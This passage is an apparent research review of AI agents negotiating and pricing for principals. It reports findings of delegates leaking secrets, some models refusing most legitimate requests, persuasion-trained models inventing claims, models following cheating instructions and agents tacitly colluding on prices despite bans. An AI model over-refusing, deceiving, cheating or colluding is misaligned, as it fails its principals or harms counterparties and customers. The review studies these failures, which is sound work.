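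The split of the profit depended on which company made the models. Under the same style of prompt, buyers got an average of 40 per cent when both sides used an OpenAI model, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. This limits what a principal can learn from Project Deal, which used two models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got slightly more as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent and GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies, so a model that represents buyers well may represent sellers poorly.

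The largest influence on the division was a number in the prompt, the discount factor, which tells an agent what fraction of a deal's value remains after one more round. In the standard theory of alternating offers, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players who know everything about each other agree at once, and the one who makes the first offer gets

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the total, where δ₁ is that player's discount factor and δ₂ the other's. If both are 0.9, the first player gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 per cent. If the first player's falls to 0.4, its share is 0.1 / 0.64, or 16 per cent, because the other side can afford to wait and the first player can't.

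In the experiment, these numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design produced. A principal in a hurry can therefore gain by telling its delegate to negotiate as if it had plenty of time. But the researchers told both agents both numbers. In a real negotiation, the other side would have to guess how patient a delegate was, and the other principal could give its own delegate the same instruction.

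A discount factor may matter more than a request to bargain hard, because the discount factor changes which offers the agent should accept, while the request may change little besides the agent's tone.

### What a delegate owes its principal

An AI delegate can get a seller a good price but break its word or reveal private facts to do so. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests for this using five duties that American law places on human agents. Three count towards the main score, called faithful success: the delegate must not accept terms worse than its principal's limit, must ask before exceeding its authority, and must keep confidences. Faithful success also requires the right outcome, which is a deal if an acceptable one exists and no deal otherwise. The test reports the other two duties, candour and diligence, separately.

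Liu's test uses a fixed program instead of a judge. The program simulates the principal, who answers requests for permission and sometimes tightens the limit partway through. A second program controls the other side's offers. If the delegate reveals the lowest amount its principal would accept, the second program offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer. Liu first tried a simple rule-based delegate, which won on average 70 per cent of the gain available above its principal's limit. When Liu added a single sentence that revealed the limit, the delegate's share fell to zero. Today's language models often fail to exploit a revealed limit, so the test is harsher than many real encounters would be.

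Across 17 open-weight models, the rate of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, while the rule-based delegate reached 92 per cent. Depending on the model, delegates revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. Of all the deals the models made, 48 per cent broke at least one duty. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, so the deal rate is a fair guide for choosing a model, though not for judging whether a particular deal was sound. A principal who labels every completed sale a success would reward many breaches. The reasoning models ran with thinking off or at a low setting and might do better with more time to think.

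### Leaks and refusals

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test that penalises delegates that fail to protect their principals' interests and also those that refuse to help, since a delegate could keep every secret by refusing to talk. The delegate receives a briefing from its principal and then talks separately with a counterparty, played by another language model. In one example, the principal is selling a car for $15,000, would accept $12,000 and does not want the buyer to know this. The delegate can fail by naming the minimum, giving in to an ultimatum, hinting that the seller is eager, or putting a secret in a written advertisement. Some cases concern the confidences of third parties, such as witnesses. In others, the principal makes an ordinary request, such as summarising the principal's own notes, and the delegate fails if it refuses.

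Li and Shi judge delegates using a program and two language models. The program searches the transcript for each secret in several possible wordings. The models, GPT-5-mini as the main judge and Claude Haiku as the second, then decide whether the delegate failed its principal, and mark whether it leaked information or refused a legitimate request. Li and Shi call any such failure "harm", so a delegate that refuses everything has a high harm rate even though it leaks nothing.

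They tested 13 models on 36 situations, each with three versions of the instructions. Nine models each failed less than 20 per cent of the tests, and GLM-4.6 failed 46 per cent. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed 54 to 75 per cent, almost always by refusing.

| Models | Situations | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine with low harm | original | 14% | 12% |
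| nine with low harm | new | 9% | 18% |
| three with high harm | original | 67% | 3% |
| three with high harm | new | 82% | 1% |

The original set deliberately contained many ordinary requests, which raises the harm rate of any model that refuses too much. The new set was balanced across the kinds of failure, and the gap remained. (Two of the nine low-harm models have no results on the new set.)

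In their single harm rate, the researchers weight refusing to summarise notes the same as revealing a minimum price. A principal with one dangerous secret might weigh these harms differently and still prefer a model from the second group.

### Two remedies and a trade-off

Li and Shi's first remedy is seven rules that developers add to the prompt. The delegate should treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims of urgency or authority may be tactics. It should refuse without saying what it is holding back, since "I can't discuss that" reveals less than "I can't share their medical history". It should never offer the principal's limit itself and should keep any permitted concession in reserve.

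The rules lowered Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent, but they made no clear difference across the nine low-harm models as a group and made the three cautious models worse. GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44 to 76 per cent in one run, because the rules added grounds for suspicion to a model that already refused too much.

The rules also led delegates to mistake their own principals for strangers. In 12 tests designed to provoke this mistake, the delegate refused its principal's request nine times. Labeling each message to show who the delegate was talking to cut the refusals to three.

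The second remedy trains a small model to behave like a larger one that has the rules in its prompt, so that the small model no longer needs them. The small model writes replies, and at each word or part of a word, the program compares the probabilities that the two models give to the possible continuations. The penalty is

Σ p_large · ln(p_large / p_small),

summed over the large model's 20 most likely continuations. If the large model is 90 per cent sure of one continuation and gives another 10 per cent, while the small model gives each 50 per cent, the penalty is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

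For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average number of failures in 108 tests from 47.8 to 39.2, according to GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku judged the same transcripts and found a drop only from 42.6 to 41.4, which could be chance. The program that searches for secrets found no significant change either. Three AI judges had agreed on all 60 transcripts from larger models, but Li and Shi had chosen transcripts with a clear verdict. In borderline cases, whether training appears to have made the delegate more loyal depends on which outside judge is used.

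Repeating the training moved the models back and forth between the two kinds of failure, as these counts out of 108 tests show.

| Small model | Round of training | Leaks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | first | 13 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | second | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | fifth | 19 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | first | 3 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | second | 9 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | third | 7 | 15 |

Leaks and blocked requests trade off because a delegate has to guess whether a request is legitimate before it answers. Making it more suspicious of all requests prevents some leaks but also blocks more of its principal's requests. To reduce both failures, the delegate must get better at guessing, which the labels on messages helped it do.

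Li and Shi argue that the trade-off is structural, so no change of method will remove it. When they applied reinforcement learning to the best version of Qwen3-8B, failures rose from 33 to 46. Using 4.2 times as much training data made results worse, and combining a reward that reduced leaks with one that reduced harm did no better than either alone. They also cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8 and reported that the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

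This evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that the methods tried on small models did not escape the trade-off. Llama's third round was an exception, with fewer leaks and fewer refusals than its second, although Llama revealed a principal's limit three times instead of twice. The Anthropic example concerns honesty, not willingness to help one's principal.

### Training for loyalty against an opponent

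In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained delegates directly for loyalty, which they define as control over information in both directions. A loyal delegate does not let the other side work out exploitable facts, and does not let the other side's claims distort its decisions.

For the first part, the delegate's reward for a reply is

R = U − 0.5 · L.

U measures, from 0 to 1, how far the reply advances the principal's task. L is the share of the principal's secrets that the other side can recover from the reply, with serious secrets counting up to three times as much as minor ones. Suppose the van seller has three secrets: a minimum price (weight 3), a move abroad next month (weight 2) and a lack of other offers (weight 1). A reply reveals the move completely, which scores 1, and hints vaguely at the minimum price, which scores 0.33. Then L is (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1) / 6, or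 about 0.5. If U is 0.67, the reward is 0.42, compared with 0.67 for an equally useful reply that reveals no secrets.

The researchers measure what a reply reveals by showing the conversation to an opponent, another language model that knows none of the secrets. The opponent writes down what it can infer and continues the negotiation. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compares those inferences with the real secrets to get L, and also scores U. The program collects several replies to the same message, and training favours those that score above the group's average, while the opponent stays unchanged.

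When the researchers removed the guesser and had the judge check replies directly against the list of secrets, the trained delegate's leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. Perhaps a judge looking for "moving abroad in June" misses a remark such as "we'd need the money by the 30th", from which an opponent would infer a deadline.

The second part of the reward needs no opponent. The delegate reads a mixture of genuine and manipulative material, such as invented endorsements, and chooses among several options. Its reward is

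R = −1 + 1.5 · D + 0.5 · F.

A program sets D to 1 if the delegate picks the option that the genuine evidence supports, and to 0 otherwise. F is the share of the delegate's stated reasons that the genuine evidence supports, according to the AI judge. A right choice for good reasons scores 1, a right choice for bad reasons scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores at most −0.5.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the final tests.

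| Model | Leakage, before → after | Usefulness, before → after | Correct decisions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |

Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 per cent, scored 66 per cent for usefulness and made 88 per cent of decisions correctly. The small models came close to it on leakage, and one leaked less, but all were more easily misled.

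The trained Qwen3-4B was also tested on PrincipalBench, where its refusals fell from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent of tests and its leaks from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent. The larger model that Li and Shi had trained refused in 29.6 per cent and leaked in 12.0 per cent. The drop in refusals without more leaks is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two. The remaining leaks suggest that keeping secrets under sustained pressure is harder than keeping them in a single reply, which is how Huang and colleagues measured leakage.

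The Qwen and Llama models kept more than 80 per cent of their reduction in leakage against Claude Haiku 4.5, which had played no part in their training. An opponent that learned from each encounter might still find questions that make them leak information.

AI judges supplied most of the verdicts here too. Four people, also outsiders, rated samples of 60 cases for each part, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the judge's, at 0.78 for leakage and 0.74 for usefulness. Nobody asked a principal whether a secret was worth keeping, although the reward depends on it. With a weight of 0.5 on leakage, raising a reply's usefulness from 0.67 to 1 increases the reward even if the reply gives away 65 per cent of the principal's secrets. A seller with a painful reason for selling might want a much higher weight, while a seller in a hurry might want a lower one.

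Delegates might also learn to protect secrets by lying. The researchers checked 500 negotiation replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent, with similar rates both times. They left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, such as a previous visa refusal on an immigration form, so delegates trained this way have had no practice in recognising what the other side is entitled to know. A van's buyer, for example, might feel entitled to know about the worn gearbox.

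## Who is harmed when agents serve only their principals?

A delegate can keep its principal's secrets, get a good price and still do harm. If the van seller's delegate falsely tells the buyer that the gearbox is new, and the buyer pays £9,500 because of it, the seller may well label that negotiation a success. The buyer loses money but, as a party to the deal, may later find out and complain. People outside the deal can be harmed too. If the gearbox fails on a motorway, it also endangers other drivers, who were not asked to compare records of the negotiation.

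A stronger agent can also cost the other side money without saying anything false, as Opus did in Project Deal. Deception is a separate problem that training for results can make more common.

### Learning to deceive an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) rewarded models for winning an audience's approval. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote several messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose.

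The table gives results for a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
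| elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The increases are large relative to the starting rates but small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading posts, for example, nearly tripled to about five in a hundred. Persuasion and deception did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

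The simulated audience had no money at stake, so it was closer to an overseer than to a party, but it still rewarded some false claims. It saw only the messages, whereas GPT-4o could compare them with the source. An outside judge is no safeguard if a delegate can persuade it and it can't check the facts. Real people were open to persuasion too, preferring the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

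The effect was much larger in an experiment with a stubborn listener. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror who initially thought a conviction was only 10 per cent likely to be right. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that figure after three rounds of argument. Training Qwen3-4B as the prosecutor increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points and the number of claims it invented from about one per trial to more than six. In a real trial, the main victim would be the defendant, who has no part in the exchange between prosecutor and juror.

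Some of these inventions were probably mistakes. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the trained models were wrong more often than the untrained ones. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at doing so but hardly reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalties worked better, cutting the use of these tactics by 57 per cent in Qwen3-4B when an AI auditor looked for 11 of them and deducted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. The model still became 27 per cent more persuasive. The penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced distortion of the facts.

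Deception can have sources other than training for results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which studied agents with a business incentive, the original model already deceived in 51 per cent of cases. Rewarding it for business results did not clearly raise that figure. Only one honesty-directed method clearly helped, and it lowered the figure only to 40 per cent.

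### Principals who want their agents to cheat

Delegates may also deceive because their principals want them to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point, so people could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it, or setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

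About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set the dial. The researchers attribute this to examples and goals letting people get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. The dial figure may exaggerate the drop, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest and a random choice would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when they analysed the size of the reported numbers.

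Choosing between sets of examples is much like giving preference labels, because the principal only has to point to the behaviour it likes. In a supplementary study, people who picked an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents. A seller who would never write the instruction "lie about the gearbox" might likewise look at two negotiation records and pick the one in which the delegate lied and got £500 more.

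Human agents often refuse to cheat for their principals. When principals wrote instructions to cheat fully, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of them, even though refusing lowered their pay. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These are old models, and current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions reduced cheating the most. A general reminder about fairness did less, so a developer would have to foresee and ban each kind of cheating.

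In the tax task, people earned money and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Every dollar they hid therefore cost the Red Cross 35 cents, though it had no say in the decision. On average, people told human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and told machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent.

Delegation can make people more or less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them less selfish in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The same paper describes an experiment in which people who had to share money with a stranger tended to choose the human agents who would give the least away. The difference may be that principals in the group game also suffer if the group fails.

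### How two sellers can keep prices high

The charity lost money because principals lied. Customers can lose just as much when every principal is honest.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them $1 each, and each shop leaves its price to an AI agent. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a standard formula for demand in this situation. Out of 100 potential sales, the first shop makes

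100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The customers' total gain, meaning the value they get beyond what they pay, is 25 times the natural logarithm of the expression in square brackets. To keep things simple, let each shop choose between two prices: $1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and $1.93, which a monopolist who owned both shops would charge.

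| First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 71.8 |
| $1.93 | $1.47 | 11.5 | 36.8 | 59.1 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.3 |

In a single round, this is a prisoner's dilemma between the shops, so both end up at the low price and customers benefit. Over many rounds, the agents can reach the high price without exchanging a word:

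1. One agent charges $1.93, and the other sees this and does the same. Both shops earn 33.7 a round.
2. If the second agent cuts its price to $1.47, its shop earns about 3 more in that round.
3. The first agent responds by cutting its own price to $1.47. Both shops now earn 22.2, so the second shop is more than 11 a round worse off than before its cut.
4. An agent that expects this response leaves its price at $1.93.

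Economists call this tacit collusion. If the two shopkeepers compare a record of high prices with a record of low ones, both will honestly label the high prices as better, and reward models fitted to their labels will score high prices above low ones. An overseer who adds up the shops' profits will agree with them, since the total is 67 at the high price and 44 at the low one. Only an overseer who also counts the customers' gains will see that the combined gain is 116 at the low price and 100 at the high one. The prices affect the customers, but they have no delegate and nobody collects their labels.

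Defection between these shops is ordinary competition, rather than the failure it was between delegates in the earlier examples. Training methods that restore cooperation could therefore hurt customers. For example, Advantage Alignment would credit each agent with the other shop's gains and so favour keeping the price at $1.93. A mediator or contract that served only the two shops would also favour that price.

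### Experiments with AI sellers

Fish and colleagues had a GPT-4 agent run each shop for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, but not the demand formula. It could not message the other agent. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they told the agent to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, and the shops' profits came close to a monopolist's. In the other, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and the average price was $1.69, still well above $1.47. The average price stayed the same when they added that early profits are better than late ones, although this should have made price cuts more tempting.

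The agents' plans to avoid price wars were part of the cause of the higher prices. The researchers reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by only about 4 cents on average, so other causes must also matter. When they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was $1.79, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

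Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion even when the prompt forbade it.

Businesses often buy pricing tools from different suppliers, so their agents may run on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers, using each provider's cheapest model and the least reasoning the provider allowed. The competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The last column of the table gives average profits over 20 runs, on a scale from the competitive level (0 per cent) to the monopoly level (100 per cent).

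| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% |
| four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% |
| four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% |
| four GPT-5-nano | $2.62 | −15% |
| two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| one of each | $1.41 | 2% |

GPT-5-nano's result is the worst for everyone. Its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. The sellers would probably label this outcome as bad, because it reduced their profits too. But they would have no complaint about the Claude markets, where customers paid almost the monopoly price.

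These are simulations with simple models of demand. Lee also cites evidence from a real market, although it concerns older pricing software. Profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### High prices without a cartel

Tran and Yu object in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Agents may charge too much because they misread the market, whereas a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cuts prices. To check for such punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and watched how the other seller responded.

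Researchers trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on its own profits in markets with two sellers. The untrained model charged far more than a monopolist would. After training against copies of itself, it charged close to the competitive price and ignored what the other seller did. Training against a seller that copied its last price taught it to keep prices high. Training against one that kept undercutting it often taught it to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each of these last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the pair trained against the undercutting seller responded to a price cut, and its response made the cut unprofitable in just four of nine training runs. An overseer who looked only at prices and profits could not tell these pairs apart.

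The remedy depends on why the agents overcharge. A regulator can break up a cartel by stopping its members from punishing price cuts, but agents that overcharge by mistake need better training or better information. Customers pay the same high price either way, so an overseer who wants to protect them should give it a low score in both cases.

How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices above the competitive level. Other agents saw only a summary of their past results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they played one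 another. The researchers conclude that auditors need to examine how a seller deploys its agent as well as the model and the prompt.

### Whose labels would catch each harm?

| Harm | Principals' labels | Labels from the people who lose | Overseer's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a delegate lies to the other side | reward the lie if it brings a better deal | catch it once they learn the truth | catch it if the overseer can check the facts |
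| an agent hides income from a charity | reward the lie | nobody collects them | catch it if the overseer knows the true income |
| sellers' agents keep prices high | reward high prices unless profits fall | nobody collects them | catch them if the overseer counts customers' losses |

When a delegate lies to the other side, it matters when that side gives its label. A buyer who rates the van deal right after agreeing to it may praise the delegate who lied about the gearbox, but would probably give a different answer after driving the van for a month.

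A platform could also collect labels from customers, but customers would be as partisan as sellers. They would label $1.00 as better than $1.47, even though the shops would make no profit at $1.00, and they would like a price below cost even more. An overseer who counts everyone's gains has more reason to weigh both sides' interests, but needs to see much more than one shop's records, because a price of $1.93 looks reasonable if the only other price on record is also $1.93.

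*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in an online marketplace. The sellers' messages reveal nothing because the agents respond only to each other's prices. The report therefore recommends monitoring prices across the whole marketplace and automatically suspending agents whose prices rise together. It also suggests reading the agents' written reasoning, which can help but isn't reliable evidence. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude mentioned collusion in more than a fifth of their notes, whereas GPT-5-nano almost never did. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

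The marketplace may not be a neutral overseer either, since it often earns a commission on each sale. Giving customers their own shopping agents would help only if those agents were hard to exploit. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned strategies that jointly exploited shopping agents' biases. Agents that share a reward may also learn to cooperate to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

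### Can competition solve the problem?

Competition gives sellers a reason to undercut high prices and expose rivals' lies. The experiments suggest that it helps only under some conditions.

Mixing models from different companies did not reliably lower prices in Lee's study. Markets with one seller from each company came close to the competitive price on average, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and settled on the highest price, while other models charged slightly less and took more of the sales. Across all the mixed markets, profits were not significantly lower than in markets where every seller used the same model.

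New sellers might break up collusion if they opened with low prices, but AI sellers may not do so. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this with GPT-6-Luna in the two-shop market that Fish and colleagues used. Collusion developed in three of five markets, and prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level. When a new agent replaced one colluding seller, the collusion usually ended, but only because the newcomer charged even more. Five markets are too few to show how common this is.

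Competition can also reward lying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other for clients deceived them even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Some of the strongest models won 80 per cent of contests under those instructions, but 66 per cent when they were allowed to deceive and lied more often. Clients punished heavy lying, but not enough to make honesty the winning strategy.

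### Would disclosure help?

A seller could tell customers that an AI agent sets its prices or bargains for it, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether the gearbox is worn. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, an experiment with economic games, people who could not tell whether they were dealing with a person or a model, because delegation was kept secret, earned about as much as people who knew they were dealing with a person. A label saying "AI" would therefore probably not have raised their earnings.

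Disclosing facts about the product would do more to prevent deception. A platform could require each delegate to list known defects in a standard format, and an overseer could check the list against service records.

Disclosure can do harm when agents set prices. If two shops publish how their agents will respond to a price cut, each can see that a cut would be unprofitable. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises against publishing such details because regulators could treat them as communication between competitors. Sellers also may not know what to disclose. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no. A shopkeeper who believed that answer could go on overcharging customers.

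### Who should be liable?

Liability makes a principal pay for the harm its agent does, so the principal would start to mark down that harm in its own labels. If a seller expects to refund £1,000 for every lie about a gearbox, a deal its delegate won by lying no longer looks like a success. This works best for deception, which the law already covers. El and Zou point out that the claim about the silicone watch case could break the American ban on deceptive trade practices.

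Price collusion is harder to prosecute because competition law generally requires an agreement, and the agents in these experiments never made one. It is also unclear which seller to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which followed with slightly lower prices, so a rule that punishes whoever raises the price would miss the sellers who profit most.

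Some legal scholars want the law to be able to hold AI agents accountable as well as their principals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this is needed because agents will act in ways their principals can't predict. It would require a way to tell agents apart and track each one over time. American prosecutors have so far put the burden on companies. "'The model did it' is not compliance," a Justice Department official said in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

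Any form of liability depends on tracing the harm to someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this requires a record linking each decision to the action that followed. The people harmed also need to find out, and a customer who pays 46 cents too much for a $1.47 item is unlikely to notice and even less likely to sue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined documents about AI agents and found 30 in which effects on third parties were clear. These rarely gave the people affected notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

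A regulator or platform could act on customers' behalf. *Institutional AI* compared a ban on collusion written into the prompt with outside enforcement, in markets where two sellers chose how much to supply. According to Lee's summary, enforcement reduced collusion and the ban did not. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents to be certified before they make market decisions. Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on what its owner lets it see, so certifying the model alone would not be enough.

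## Can an outsider help without replacing the parties' preferences?

A ban on price-fixing leaves each seller free to want high profits and limits only how its agent may pursue them. In a negotiation, an outsider can likewise let the buyer and the seller each judge what is good for them, while providing what they lack, such as a safe way to share secrets or a way to enforce promises.

### An AI intermediary after the deal

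Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI intermediary that acts only after the parties reach a deal. They recruited 344 American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. The pairs bargained by text chat, and 161 reached an agreement.

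About half of those pairs stopped there. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat, but not the confidential instructions describing each person's role, so it could use only what people chose to share. The model then used both interviews to draft a new agreement. Each person privately accepted or refused the draft, and the original deal stood unless both accepted.

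Of the 75 pairs with complete records, both sides accepted in 65 (87 per cent), only one side accepted in nine, and neither side accepted in one.

The drafts kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in two, but they added other terms. Seventy set out when or how the sale would close and the buyer would pay, and 65 covered who would handle the transfer and its fees. Only 12 pairs had written any term besides the price into their own agreements, and many of those terms just restated the price or who would own the domain.

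Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Average without the intermediary | Average with the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| the agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| the agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

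Satisfaction with the agreement rose by 0.74 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.11. Only the last difference in the table could easily be due to chance. People without the intermediary rated the other side's satisfaction higher than their own, so they seem to have misjudged each other.

An outsider would probably have misjudged them too. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other topic. Of the 105 people whose position on it was clear enough to classify, only 29 plainly wanted it. An overseer who assumed that a small business wants publicity would often have been wrong, and the interviews corrected that assumption. As with the Habermas Machine, the AI wrote the drafts and the people affected decided whether to adopt them.

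Each decision to accept or refuse is also a preference label. A developer could train an intermediary on these labels by rewarding it only when both sides accept. This would prevent one side's gain from making up for the other's refusal, which can happen when a reward model adds up their scores.

### Why a settled price makes people more open

Suppose the van's buyer needs it by Friday to start a new job. If the seller learns this before they agree on a price, the seller can hold out for more. Once they have agreed on £9,000, the buyer can mention the deadline more safely, because the seller cannot raise the price without the buyer's consent. The seller may then admit to wanting a quick sale too, which the seller had hidden for fear of a low offer.

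Yang and Nyarko cite a laboratory experiment by Onderstal and Yang that fits this account. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer valued most. That location was sometimes also the cheapest for them to serve. Before the auction, 42 per cent of bidders recommended it. After the auction, when competition could no longer push the price down, 94 per cent of winners did.

The protection covers only what the parties have already settled. Suppose delivery by Friday is worth £400 to the buyer and would cost the seller £50 in rearranged plans. Any extra payment between those amounts leaves both better off. If the seller learned about the £400, it could demand £390, and the buyer would still do slightly better by accepting. A confidential intermediary reduces this risk, but the seller could still exaggerate to it how inconvenient Friday would be. A smaller incentive to misreport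 therefore returns, although the original deal limits how much anyone can lose. The intermediary also doesn't ease the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit on reaching a deal, because it arrives only after the parties have one.

Earlier systems that reopened signed deals achieved much less. In one from 1997, 14 pairs with room for improvement reached the post-signing stage. Six of them reopened their deals, and three improved them. In a later study, 52 of 163 such pairs entered that stage and 21 ended with a better deal. Yang and Nyarko suggest that the older programs did worse because they relied on preferences people had stated before bargaining, which had often changed by the end, and because people had to negotiate with the other side again. However, the comparison is skewed in the new system's favour, because the older studies scored the value of each deal, while Yang and Nyarko counted accepted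 drafts.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers paid each participant $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for that person. They also told participants that partners were not competing for the bonus and could both earn a high one. A real buyer and seller know that every extra pound for one comes from the other. People with more at stake, or who expect to deal with each other again, might tell an intermediary less.

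The control group had no second stage. The other participants got an interview, attention from an AI and a chance to reconsider, and the researchers told them in advance that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Any of these could have raised satisfaction even if the new terms were no better than the old ones. A better experiment would interview both groups and then show the control group its original agreement in tidier wording. If the control group's satisfaction also rose by about 0.7 points, the new terms would explain little of the increase.

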